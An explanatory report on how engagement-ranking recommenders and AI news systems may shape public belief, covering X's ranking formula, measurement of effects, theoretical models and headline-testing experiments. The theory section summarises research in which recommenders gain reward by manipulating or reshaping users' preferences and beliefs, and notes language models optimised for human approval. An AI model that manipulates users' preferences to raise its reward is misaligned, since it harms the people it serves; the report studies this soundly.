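# How AI systems that optimise audience engagement shape what the public believes

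## How engagement ranking distributes news, and how its effects are measured

Engagement ranking orders news stories, posts and videos by how likely each person is to engage with them. Engagement means audience behaviour that software can count, such as clicking, liking, replying or continuing to watch. A recommender system (software that selects and orders items for a user) predicts this behaviour from what people did before and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement near the top. Most social media feeds work largely this way, and some news publishers use related methods on their own sites.

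Companies optimise for engagement partly because advertisers pay for attention and partly because engagement data are easy to collect. A company can record a click within seconds but cannot find out that quickly whether a story left its reader better informed, so it uses the click as an engagement proxy, a stand-in for the story's value to the reader. The proxy is imperfect because people open articles they regret opening and reply to posts because they think the posts are false. Their behaviour can also differ from their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked.

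Researchers disagree about how much engagement ranking affects public belief. Ordering the news by predicted engagement could change what people think is true, which policies they support or how they feel about political opponents. The effect could also be small, since most people already have beliefs when they come to a feed and also hear the news from other sources. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers have measured different things.

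### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveys news habits every year for its Digital News Report. Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered the 2026 survey, according to the University of Oxford. For the first time, more of them got online news from social media and video networks than from news organisations' own websites and apps. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts the social and video share at 54%. Tobitt's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that these platforms have also passed television. Social and video networks lead publishers' own sites in 30 of the 48 markets, according to PPC Land's *News sites are dying* (2026).

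AI chatbots reach fewer people. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though Tobitt notes that it did not change in the UK or the US. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, while only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If that is right, users usually read only the chatbot's version of a story.

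These figures come from people's own reports of their habits, and they count how many people use each source, however briefly. Someone who watches an hour of television news and glances at one post on a phone counts once for each. Trust in news was 37% in the same survey, the lowest since the institute began asking in 2015, but a yearly survey of this kind cannot show that feeds caused the fall.

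### One story, from newsroom to reader

In an invented example, a city council votes to charge drivers £5 to enter the city centre, and a local newspaper reporter writes a story about it.

A newspaper editor may write several headlines for a story and let software choose among them by A/B test, a randomised trial that shows different versions to different users and compares their behaviour. The newspaper runs the test, usually to maximise clicks. It also decides, sometimes with software, where the story sits on the home page, when it appears and who gets a phone alert. It may make these decisions to increase clicks, reading time or new subscriptions. Because the newspaper controls these systems, it could in principle build in its editorial values, meaning the aims it says should guide selection, such as accuracy, impartiality or public importance.

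The newspaper loses that control once it posts the link on social media. Residents repost the story with their own comments, and the platform's recommender determines who sees which version. It typically ranks posts by a combination of predicted likes, replies, shares and viewing time, with deductions for complaints. News aggregators such as Google News and Apple News are similar, in that a technology company chooses among many publishers' stories. The simplest alternative, and the usual baseline in research, is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

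Some residents will skip all of this and ask a search engine or a chatbot what the council decided. The search or AI company then uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates and interprets text, to write a summary, often from several publishers' articles. Such a system is an information agent, an AI system that finds, selects, writes or explains information for a person, often in conversation. The model's objective is harder to pin down than a feed's. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the models are optimised partly for approval, much as feeds are optimised for clicks.

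The stages affect one another. The headline that won the newspaper's test appears with the link in the feed, and a reporter who sees which stories do well there may write more like them. The reporter's response is an example of a supply effect, which is a change in what publishers and other authors produce because of what the ranking promotes.

### The ranking score

X, formerly Twitter, makes a good worked example because the company has published its formula. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, wrote that no major platform had done so before, and that the design was the standard one that most large platforms use. The ranking score, the number by which the recommender orders posts, is a weighted sum:

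score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum covers the actions a user might take on seeing the post. X (2026) listed fifteen in the documentation it released in May, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and pausing over the post. Four of them carry negative weights: marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

To build a feed, X gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that its software matches to the user's tastes. A neural network uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely the user is to take each action on each candidate post. Separate code multiplies each probability by the weight for that action, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of reading the August 2026 code with an AI model's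 help, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35. By that month the model was making about sixty predictions per post.

Twitter's engagement weights change often, so any quoted figure needs a date. In 2023 a like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, lists a reply at 27. The figures probably differ because Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, an edit that Narayanan mentions. X published a new system in January 2026 but withheld the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*.

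*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the working weights came out on 13 August 2026. X said in its announcement that it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). A like was again worth 0.5, an ordinary reply 5 and copying the link 20. If the user and the author followed each other, a reply to the author's original post earned a bonus of 15, for a total of 20.

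Later releases have already replaced some of those numbers. The newest reading comes from Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model. His thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from about the end of November 2026, gives 0.708 for a like, 20 for a reply between mutual followers and −55.72 for "not interested". The "not interested" penalty was −43.2 in August and grew in four steps.

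Suppose two of a reader's acquaintances, both mutual followers, post about the council's vote. One writes a clear summary with a map. The other writes a jibe about councillors who hate drivers, which the reader finds irritating and wrong. The weights below are those Mick reports. The probabilities are invented, and the other actions are left at zero.

| Predicted action | Weight | Summary: probability | Summary: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
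|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 20% | 0.14 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 6% | 1.20 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.2% | −0.11 | 1% | −0.56 |
| Score | | | 0.23 | | 0.66 |

The reader is nearly seven times as likely to like the summary as the jibe, yet the jibe scores almost three times as high. The published list of actions does not distinguish an angry reply from a grateful one. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* describes how people fight in the replies to a post that angers them, and how X counts the fight as engagement.

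A small change in the predictions would reverse this result. If the predicted chance of "not interested" for the jibe rose from 1% to 1.8%, the summary would rank above it. The ranking also depends on the relationship between reader and author. Under the August weights for an ordinary account, such as a newspaper that does not follow its readers back, the same probabilities give the summary a score of 0.06 and the jibe −0.12. The heavy weight on replies can therefore raise the post people argue with, and in this example it does so among mutual followers, where a reply now counts 28 times as much as a like. In 2023, after the revision, the ratio was 27 for everyone.

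Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not a count of actions already taken. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why this makes it wrong to say that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that circulated after the August release. The figure came from dividing 234, the penalty for a report, by 0.5, the weight of a like. X's programmers also set the weights partly to offset how rare an action is. If people reply to posts a tenth as often as they like them, a weight ten times as large only makes replies and likes contribute equally on average. A large weight on replies is therefore weak evidence that X values argument. It does mean that a post gains when its expected replies are unusually high relative to its expected likes, whatever moves people to reply.

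X then adjusts the total. In the August code, posts by strangers keep 75% of their score, and an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and says they earn no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is live, a post that starts a quarrel without asking for replies might escape the label. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes that Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. Likes and replies still carried weight in the release Mick read about a month later.

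Even the complete ranking formula would not show how much a given factor changes a post's reach. Narayanan gave the example of Twitter's 2023 code, which multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Their posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because reach also depends on which other posts are competing and how users respond, and those responses change later predictions. Twitter could have measured the actual effect with an A/B test, but outsiders could not work it out from the code. Narayanan also noted that Twitter could not release its trained models without exposing users' data. X has since published a miniature pre-trained model that lets outsiders run the pipeline but not reproduce a particular person's feed.

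### What studies measure

Researchers cannot determine from code how ranking affects people, so they have to observe feeds and the people who use them. The outcomes they measure fall into five groups, which the council story can illustrate.

- Exposure: which posts about the charge appear on a person's screen, and how often. An audit, a study that records what a deployed system shows and compares it with a baseline such as a chronological feed, measures this.
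- Engagement: whether the person clicks, likes, replies, shares or lingers.
- Factual belief: whether the person thinks the council approved the charge, and at what price.
- Opinion on issues: whether the person supports charging drivers.
- Affective polarisation: the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys often ask for both on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

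Exposure, engagement, factual belief, policy opinion and feelings about the other side are only loosely linked, so one can change without the others. People scroll past much of what a feed displays without reading it, so exposure can change with no change in engagement. Engagement is a poor sign of belief, because a reader who replies to the jibe may be rejecting it. A headline can also change the beliefs of people who never click on it. Someone who learns that the road charge is £5, not £15, has corrected a factual belief but may oppose the scheme as firmly as before. A week of insults from the other side could make a person like that side less without changing their opinions about road pricing.

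The effect of a ranking change also shrinks between exposure and belief. Suppose 30% of readers see a false claim about the charge after a ranking change, up from 20%, and seeing the claim makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to believe it. The share of all readers who believe it then rises by 0.10 × 0.10, or one percentage point. If about half of them believed the claim to begin with, an experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study with a few thousand participants could easily, and correctly, report a large change in exposure and no detectable change in belief.

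An experiment that changes some people's feeds for a few weeks will miss effects on beliefs that take years to form. It will also mostly miss how ranking affects what gets posted and published, because the participants' friends and the newspapers they read are still responding to the old ranking system.

### Reading the size of an effect

Percentage points are the simpler unit. When weekly chatbot use for news went from 7% to 10%, it rose by three percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Both figures are accurate, but the relative one sounds much larger when the starting figure is small. For example, a ranking change that "increases exposure to false stories by 50%" might raise their share of a feed from 2% to 3%.

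Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose the gap in warmth between the parties has a standard deviation of 30 degrees among the people in a study. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is 3 degrees. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

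Standard deviations do not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. If support for the road charge rises by 0.1 s.d. across a whole city, that could mean a rise from 50% to about 54%, or from 10% to about 12%. The size of a standard deviation also depends on who took part. A 3-degree change that counts as 0.1 s.d. in one group would count as 0.2 s.d. in a group whose answers spread half as widely, so two studies can report different effects for an identical change in feeling. Where a study also gives results on the raw scale, they are worth checking.

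How much an effect matters depends only partly on its size. In a country with 50 million adults, one percentage point is half a million people, which might decide a close referendum but would go unnoticed in most other settings. An average can also hide a large change in a small group, such as the heaviest users.

Finally, "no significant effect" can mean either that any average effect was tiny or that the study could not rule out a larger one. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with their data. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 s.d. rules out all but a tiny average effect over the period of the study. An interval from −0.15 to 0.15 s.d. is also centred on zero, but is compatible with the feed having moved the typical participant by as much as 4 or 5 degrees on the scale above.

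## Theory: how optimising for engagement could change beliefs

A system that ranks news by predicted engagement could change beliefs in four ways. It could pick less accurate stories because they attract more clicks, treat what people click on impulse as what they want to read, shift readers' interests towards those that are easiest to satisfy, or change what writers produce. Each depends on assumptions that could be false, but all four could happen even if nobody at the company wants to misinform readers.

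### Choosing the most clickable version

Suppose the newspaper covering the road charge writes several headlines and keeps the one that wins the most clicks. Each headline has some click appeal and some accuracy, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal with correlation r, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average accuracy changes in a straight line as click appeal rises. A headline with click appeal x then has an expected accuracy of r × x. The winner has the highest click appeal of the n candidates, so:

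expected accuracy of the winner = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

The table works this out for three values of r, all invented for illustration.

| Candidates | Winner's expected click appeal | Expected accuracy, r = −0.2 | Expected accuracy, r = 0 | Expected accuracy, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

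A correlation of −0.2 is weak. Click appeal would account for only 4% of the variation in accuracy, and an editor comparing two headlines would probably not notice the pattern. Yet the candidate with the most click appeal out of 100 would on average be at about the 31st percentile for accuracy. Expected accuracy falls slowly as more candidates are added, reaching 0.65 standard deviations below the mean with 1,000. The result is similar for a feed, which chooses many posts at once. If X picked 35 posts out of 3,000 purely on click appeal, their expected accuracy would average 0.52 standard deviations below the mean.

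Choosing by clicks does not reduce accuracy if r is zero, however many candidates there are, and it improves accuracy if r is positive, though not as much as choosing for accuracy directly would. With ten candidates and r = 0.2, the most clickable headline is 0.31 s.d. more accurate than average, while the most accurate one is 1.54 s.d. above average.

In principle, the newspaper could also cancel the loss easily by adding accuracy to the score. When r = −0.2, giving accuracy one fifth of the weight of click appeal would return the winner's expected accuracy to average, but the newspaper would need a way to measure accuracy.

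Several things could make the real effect smaller than the table suggests. An A/B test measures click appeal with some error, which weakens the selection. The relationship might not stay linear at the extremes, for example if readers stop clicking on headlines that look absurd. And the standard deviation of accuracy may be tiny among headlines that one careful editor wrote for the same story, though it could be large on an open platform where anyone can post about the road charge.

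The argument fails wherever r is zero or positive among the candidates that editors and platforms choose between. r probably varies by subject and audience. A driver who wants to know when the charge starts may well click on the most informative headline. Even where r is negative, a less accurate headline changes what people think only if they believe it.

### When behaviour reveals impulse

Readers can regret reading a story even when it is accurate. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

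The user reads items one after another. To the reflective self, an item is worth v on average, and reading it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Separately, each item has probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

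A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user gets something out of the items and reads 1/(1 − q) of them on average. In the second, the user no longer gets anything out of them and continues only as long as each item hooks them, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. The user loses W on each of these extra items.

expected items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

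The reflective self does not open the app if the net value would be negative. The numbers below are invented, with v = 1.5 and W = 1 throughout.

| Content | q | p | Items read | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

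The second and third kinds of content both raise the average session from 10 items to 14, but the user benefits seven times as much from one as from the other. The platform sees only the session length. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-intentioned platform would have this problem, as would a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed from the user's own activity. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, its engagement figures would rise steadily until the content passed the level in the last row, when the user would quit altogether.

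Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because people may also enjoy the things that hook them. Suppose v is 1.5 + 0.4p, so that it rises as content becomes more moreish. Net value then climbs from 5 to 6 as p rises to 0.5, and falls after that. It reaches zero when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at almost 19 items. Maximising engagement therefore serves the user well only while p is below about 0.5.

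This model does not include beliefs, so connecting it to them requires the further assumption that the items which hook people also leave them with a different picture of events. A resident might want to understand the road charge but spend the evening reading quarrels about it. They would end up less informed than they meant to be, though not necessarily misinformed.

The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit on average. Users who never foresee the wasted hour would keep coming back, so the platform would not be warned by their quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. That fits the model but has other possible explanations. Asking users to rate their sessions afterwards would provide better evidence. If those ratings rose with engagement across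 the kinds of content that platforms choose between, the gap between impulse and judgement would matter little in practice.

### Changing the user

In both arguments so far, the reader's tastes stay fixed while the software chooses among stories. But stories can change tastes, and a system that predicts clicks might predict more accurately by changing its readers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself caused. A news recommender could cause one by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by narrowing the interests of those who stay. Someone who opens every story about the road charge and nothing else is easier to predict than someone who reads a bit of everything.

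Whether a system gains by changing a user depends largely on its horizon, the length of time over which its designers count rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy item, which scores −100, but it changes him so that he values each later one at +100. A system that looks one step ahead will not show him the first item. If the system shows him conspiracies every time, its total score is zero over two steps and positive over three or more.

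The original Bob would never have wanted this, but the new Bob would object if it stopped. A system that adds up the engagement recorded at each moment favours whichever Bob engages more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can irreversibly switch the person from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy makes the switch. The loss from changing the person occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step, so even a small gain per step eventually outweighs a large loss.

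A system that predicts only the next click has less incentive to reshape its users, because the benefit would come after that click. X's published score is roughly of this kind, since it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. A short horizon does not remove the problem, because some ways of influencing people increase clicks immediately. Clickbait, for example, earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click would choose it every time, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait, but it can also make reshaping users worthwhile.

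Even when a system is designed to maximise only its immediate reward, the process that trains it can favour behaviour that raises later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that maximises only its current score should defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large groups of learners trained this way often ended up cooperating, although each was still meant to maximise only its current score, because the replacement step had selected learners that happened to act in ways that raised their later scores.

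The same thing happened in their toy news recommender. In that simulation, seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often when they like the top story. Adding the outer process made the recommender accurate sooner and moved users' interests further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer process moved interests further than those without it only if they were right more than 60% of the time. Below that accuracy, they moved interests less.

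A company could create an outer process like this without meaning to. Its engineers might build a system that predicts only the next click, test dozens of versions, and keep whichever retains the most users over several months. The A/B tests would then select for long-term influence, even though the ranking code never refers to it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two horizons directly, again in simulation. The simulated users began with similar tastes and gradually shifted towards tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by steering users towards those tastes. The long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a system that looked a single step ahead. But when the researchers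 scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the single-step system 1.99. Both systems shifted users' tastes, but the long-horizon system shifted them much further. Training the long-horizon system with a penalty for such shifts raised its score by original tastes to 6.21 and cut engagement to 5.28, a drop of about 30%.

Simulations like these can show that an incentive is strong enough to produce the behaviour under stated assumptions. By changing only the horizon, researchers can also isolate the design choice that triggers it. Simulations cannot show how easily real readers change, because the researchers decide how easily the simulated ones do. Krueger and colleagues built shifting interests into their environment, and the 2022 study used a set-up chosen so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Carroll and colleagues wrote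 at the time that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then giving everyone the same neutral feed and comparing what they choose. If the two groups chose alike, the longer horizon would not have changed their tastes in any lasting way. Researchers would have to measure beliefs separately. The 2024 paper's framework covers beliefs because it includes anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions. The paper also extends the argument to language models that learn from people's ratings.

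### Changing what gets written

Experiments on individual people's feeds mostly miss how ranking affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people who post learn what spreads, gradually changing the information available to everyone. In his view, this explains how mixed results on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information.

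A hypothetical example shows how large an effect an experiment could miss. Suppose one in ten posts about a city's politics is a jibe, and ranking makes each jibe 10% more likely to appear in a feed than other posts. Suppose also that people who post notice which posts reached an audience and copy them in proportion to that reach. The ratio of jibes to other posts then grows by 10% with each round of posting, and after 20 rounds jibes make up 43% of all posts.

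A researcher now moves a random group of users to a chronological feed. Jibes make up 43% of what they see, compared with 45% for users who keep the ranked feed. The researcher correctly reports that switching a person's feed changes their exposure by about two percentage points. But if the platform had never ranked feeds, the share would have stayed at 10% for everybody. The experiment cannot detect the rise from 10% to 43% because that rise affected both groups.

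The same problem affects studies that compare heavy and light users. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, found no statistically significant link between using any of four platforms and a decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against a large effect of personal use, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a change in the supply of content that also reaches light users through friends, newspapers and television.

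The large number in the example comes from assuming that authors copy success without limit. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, give some support for the learning step, reporting that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. But people also post for reasons other than likes, and audiences may tire of similar jibes. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, found that divisive subjects earned candidates for the US Congress more engagement but that this did not make them more likely to raise those subjects. The candidates could still have changed their tone, if not their choice of subject.

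A change in supply also does not guarantee a change in belief. If reading one false post barely changes anyone's beliefs, reading three may not do much either. Clementson's argument is a reason not to infer a small total effect from a small experimental one, but it does not show that the total effect is large. A platform could test the supply step by changing its ranking for a whole country or language, then comparing what authors there produce with what authors elsewhere produce. If their output stayed the same over a year or two, that would count against the argument, at least for that platform. The supply step matters especially for X if its ranking favours ragebait, as concluded by an audit described in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026).

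### Two studies of ranked news lists

Readers can change a ranking even if no writer responds to it, because their clicks and likes move some stories up the list. The new order then affects what the next readers click. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) modelled this loop and then ran the loop with human participants in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

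In the model, users arrive one at a time and see a list of ten articles about the same event. Each user and article has a political position on a five-point scale, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). A user's chance of clicking on an article depends on its place in the list and on how their political positions match. The user may then like or share it. A click adds one point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η points. The articles with the most points go to the top.

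A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. Left, centre and right users each have their own list, and the points an article earns from one group are multiplied by 1 − λ when they count towards the other two groups' lists. At λ = 0, everyone sees the same order. At λ = 1, each group's list is unaffected by what the other groups do.

In an experiment in May and June 2025, 432 Americans saw randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Moving up one place made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so one at the top was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as one at the bottom. People also preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum. Centrists chose centrist articles at twice the rate expected by chance, and people at the extremes chose matching articles at about 1.5 times the chance rate. After clicking,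 about half of those at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

The difference in liking gives people at the extremes modestly more say in the ranking. With η set at 100, a click from someone on the far left is worth 51 points on average, while a click from a moderate or centrist is worth between 31 and 41. In simulations using the measured behaviour, rewarding likes and shares pushed consumption towards the extremes, and so did personalisation. Personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation, defined here as the distance between the average article that right-leaning users click and the average that left-leaning users click. When each side has its own list, the other side's clicks no longer move that list towards the centre.

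The researchers then ran the loop with 1,534 people, whose clicks, likes and shares updated the lists that later participants saw. They compared a shared list ranked by clicks alone (λ = 0, η = 0) with fully separate lists that heavily rewarded likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). Under the second system, left-leaning and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. Centrist users' choices did not change significantly. The average position of the clicked articles moved further from the centre on all four topics, and the shift was significant on all but climate change. Polarisation rose on every topic except gender.

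The comparison list also ranked articles by a form of engagement, clicks, and centrist articles did best on it, with an average place of 2.4 out of ten. In the personalised version, their average place fell to 3.9 for left-leaning users and 5.5 for right-leaning ones. The outcome depended on which behaviour earned points and whose behaviour counted, so engagement ranking did not favour extreme articles as such.

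D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the two changes only together, so the evidence on their separate roles comes from the simulations. The settings were also extreme, since one like or share outweighed 100 plain clicks and the groups had no influence on one another's lists. Each combination of topic and ranking system ran only three times. That is too few for a significance test that treats each run as one observation, so the researchers tested individual clicks and then blocks of 10 to 50 clicks. Both approaches gave the same pattern of results.

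Across topics and ranking systems, the simulated and experimental results had a correlation of 0.88. This is good evidence that the model captures how the loop works on this website, which a purely invented population could not have provided. It is weaker evidence about a live platform, because the behaviour used to build and check the model came from paid volunteers who had to click on exactly one of ten labelled articles, while real users can scroll past all ten. Each participant also saw only one list per topic, so the experiment measured how a changed list affects choices, not whether anyone's opinions changed.

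Participants in that experiment could not see how many likes an article had, although people on most platforms can. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, used the same kind of list to compare the influence of political position, rank and visible likes. They showed lists without like counts to 166 people in March 2026 and lists with like counts to 204 people in September. They randomised both the order of the articles and the counts. Each person made four choices, for 1,480 in total.

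In the September lists, the top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most likes received 21%, and the one with the fewest 7.2%. The researchers used a fitted choice model to estimate what would happen if the articles with the fewest and most likes swapped counts. The predicted chance of a click on the article that gained the higher count typically rose from 4–8% to 12–24%. Visible counts alone predicted people's choices better than either rank or political position alone, and a model with all three did best.

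On a platform that displays likes, they could therefore strengthen the feedback loop in two ways, by moving an article up the ranking and by making it more attractive at any position. The choice model multiplies these two advantages. Based on the observed averages, an article with both the top position and the most likes would get roughly six or seven times as many clicks as an otherwise identical article with neither.

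Likes influenced clicks more than rank did, partly because the researchers made the differences in like counts obvious, with numbers from a handful to the thousands. On a feed where most posts have similar counts, rank might matter more. The study also did not randomly assign participants to see or not see counts, and the group that saw them took part six months later. It therefore shows that a higher count attracts more clicks than a lower one, but it does not show what would happen if a platform hid its counts.

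## Headline experiments: what wins clicks and what readers come to believe

A headline test isolates one part of engagement optimisation, the effect of a headline's wording on clicks, by changing the wording and keeping the story the same. Researchers have had to run separate experiments to find out what the wording leads readers to believe.

### How a headline test works

In a fixed A/B test, the newspaper shows each headline to an equal share of visitors for a set period, then shows everyone the winner. Suppose it tries two headlines on the road charge story. The editors don't know it, but 1% of the people who see headline A will click on it, and 1.5% of those who see headline B. If 3,000 visitors see each one, the newspaper can expect 30 clicks on A and 45 on B, or 75 in total. It could have expected 90 if all 6,000 had seen B, so it gets about 15 fewer clicks by running the test.

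This matters because a news story may attract readers for only a few hours. Many publishers therefore use a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards the leading headline while the test is still running. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A basic version shows the current leader 90% of the time and a random headline the other 10%. Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing software, warns in its help page *Thompson Sampling Methodology* that this basic version can take a long time to reach a conclusion.

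Chartbeat instead uses a method called Thompson sampling. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes a rival product that uses the same method and tests up to ten headlines per story. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each headline's possible click rates. If it starts with no information, then after c clicks in n views the distribution is Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1), a curve that peaks at the observed click rate and narrows as views accumulate. For each new visitor, the algorithm draws one random click rate from each headline's curve and shows the headline with the highest draw, so each headline's share of the traffic equals the current probability that it is the best.

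The table shows the two headlines over three batches of 2,000 visitors. The algorithm updates its curves after each batch. The click counts are rounded expected values.

| Batch | Views of A | Clicks on A | Views of B | Clicks on B | Probability that B is better, after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 15 | 84% |
| Second | 327 | 3 | 1,673 | 25 | 90% |
| Third | 198 | 2 | 1,802 | 27 | 92% |

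The bandit gets 82 clicks from 6,000 visitors, against 75 for the fixed test. But the newspaper learns less about headline A, which only 1,525 people saw. Early luck also matters more with the bandit. A has about a 14% chance of getting more clicks than B in the first batch, and the algorithm would then send most of the second batch to A, the worse headline.

Publishers can choose a target other than clicks. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* describes "engaged clicks", which count only visitors who read the page for a sustained period. This measure penalises headlines that disappoint people as soon as the page opens, but a headline that leaves readers with the wrong idea can still score well if they keep reading.

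### What won clicks at Upworthy

The best public evidence on headline tests comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 and known for headlines written to spread on social media. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising ones on visitors. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of the tests Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*. The data include views and clicks for each version but nothing about individual readers. According to the archive's website, the team reserved 22,743 of the tests for researchers whose analysis plans had already passed peer review, which makes it harder to find a pattern in the data and then claim to have predicted it.

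Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used this reserved set of about 105,000 story versions, which had received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views. After removing tests in which the headline did not vary, the researchers had 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary (the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful") and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

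These changes are relative, and the average click-through rate was only 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a single test, Upworthy would have needed to show each version about 2.1 million times, but the average headline in the study had about 3,800 views. An editor could not have noticed the effect of one word, and researchers detected it only by pooling thousands of tests.

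Whole headlines differed far more than this. In a test of four headlines about a girl's reaction to some cartoons, the best had a click-through rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%. Negative wording is only a small part of what makes a headline win. Length had a stronger effect, with longer headlines doing better.

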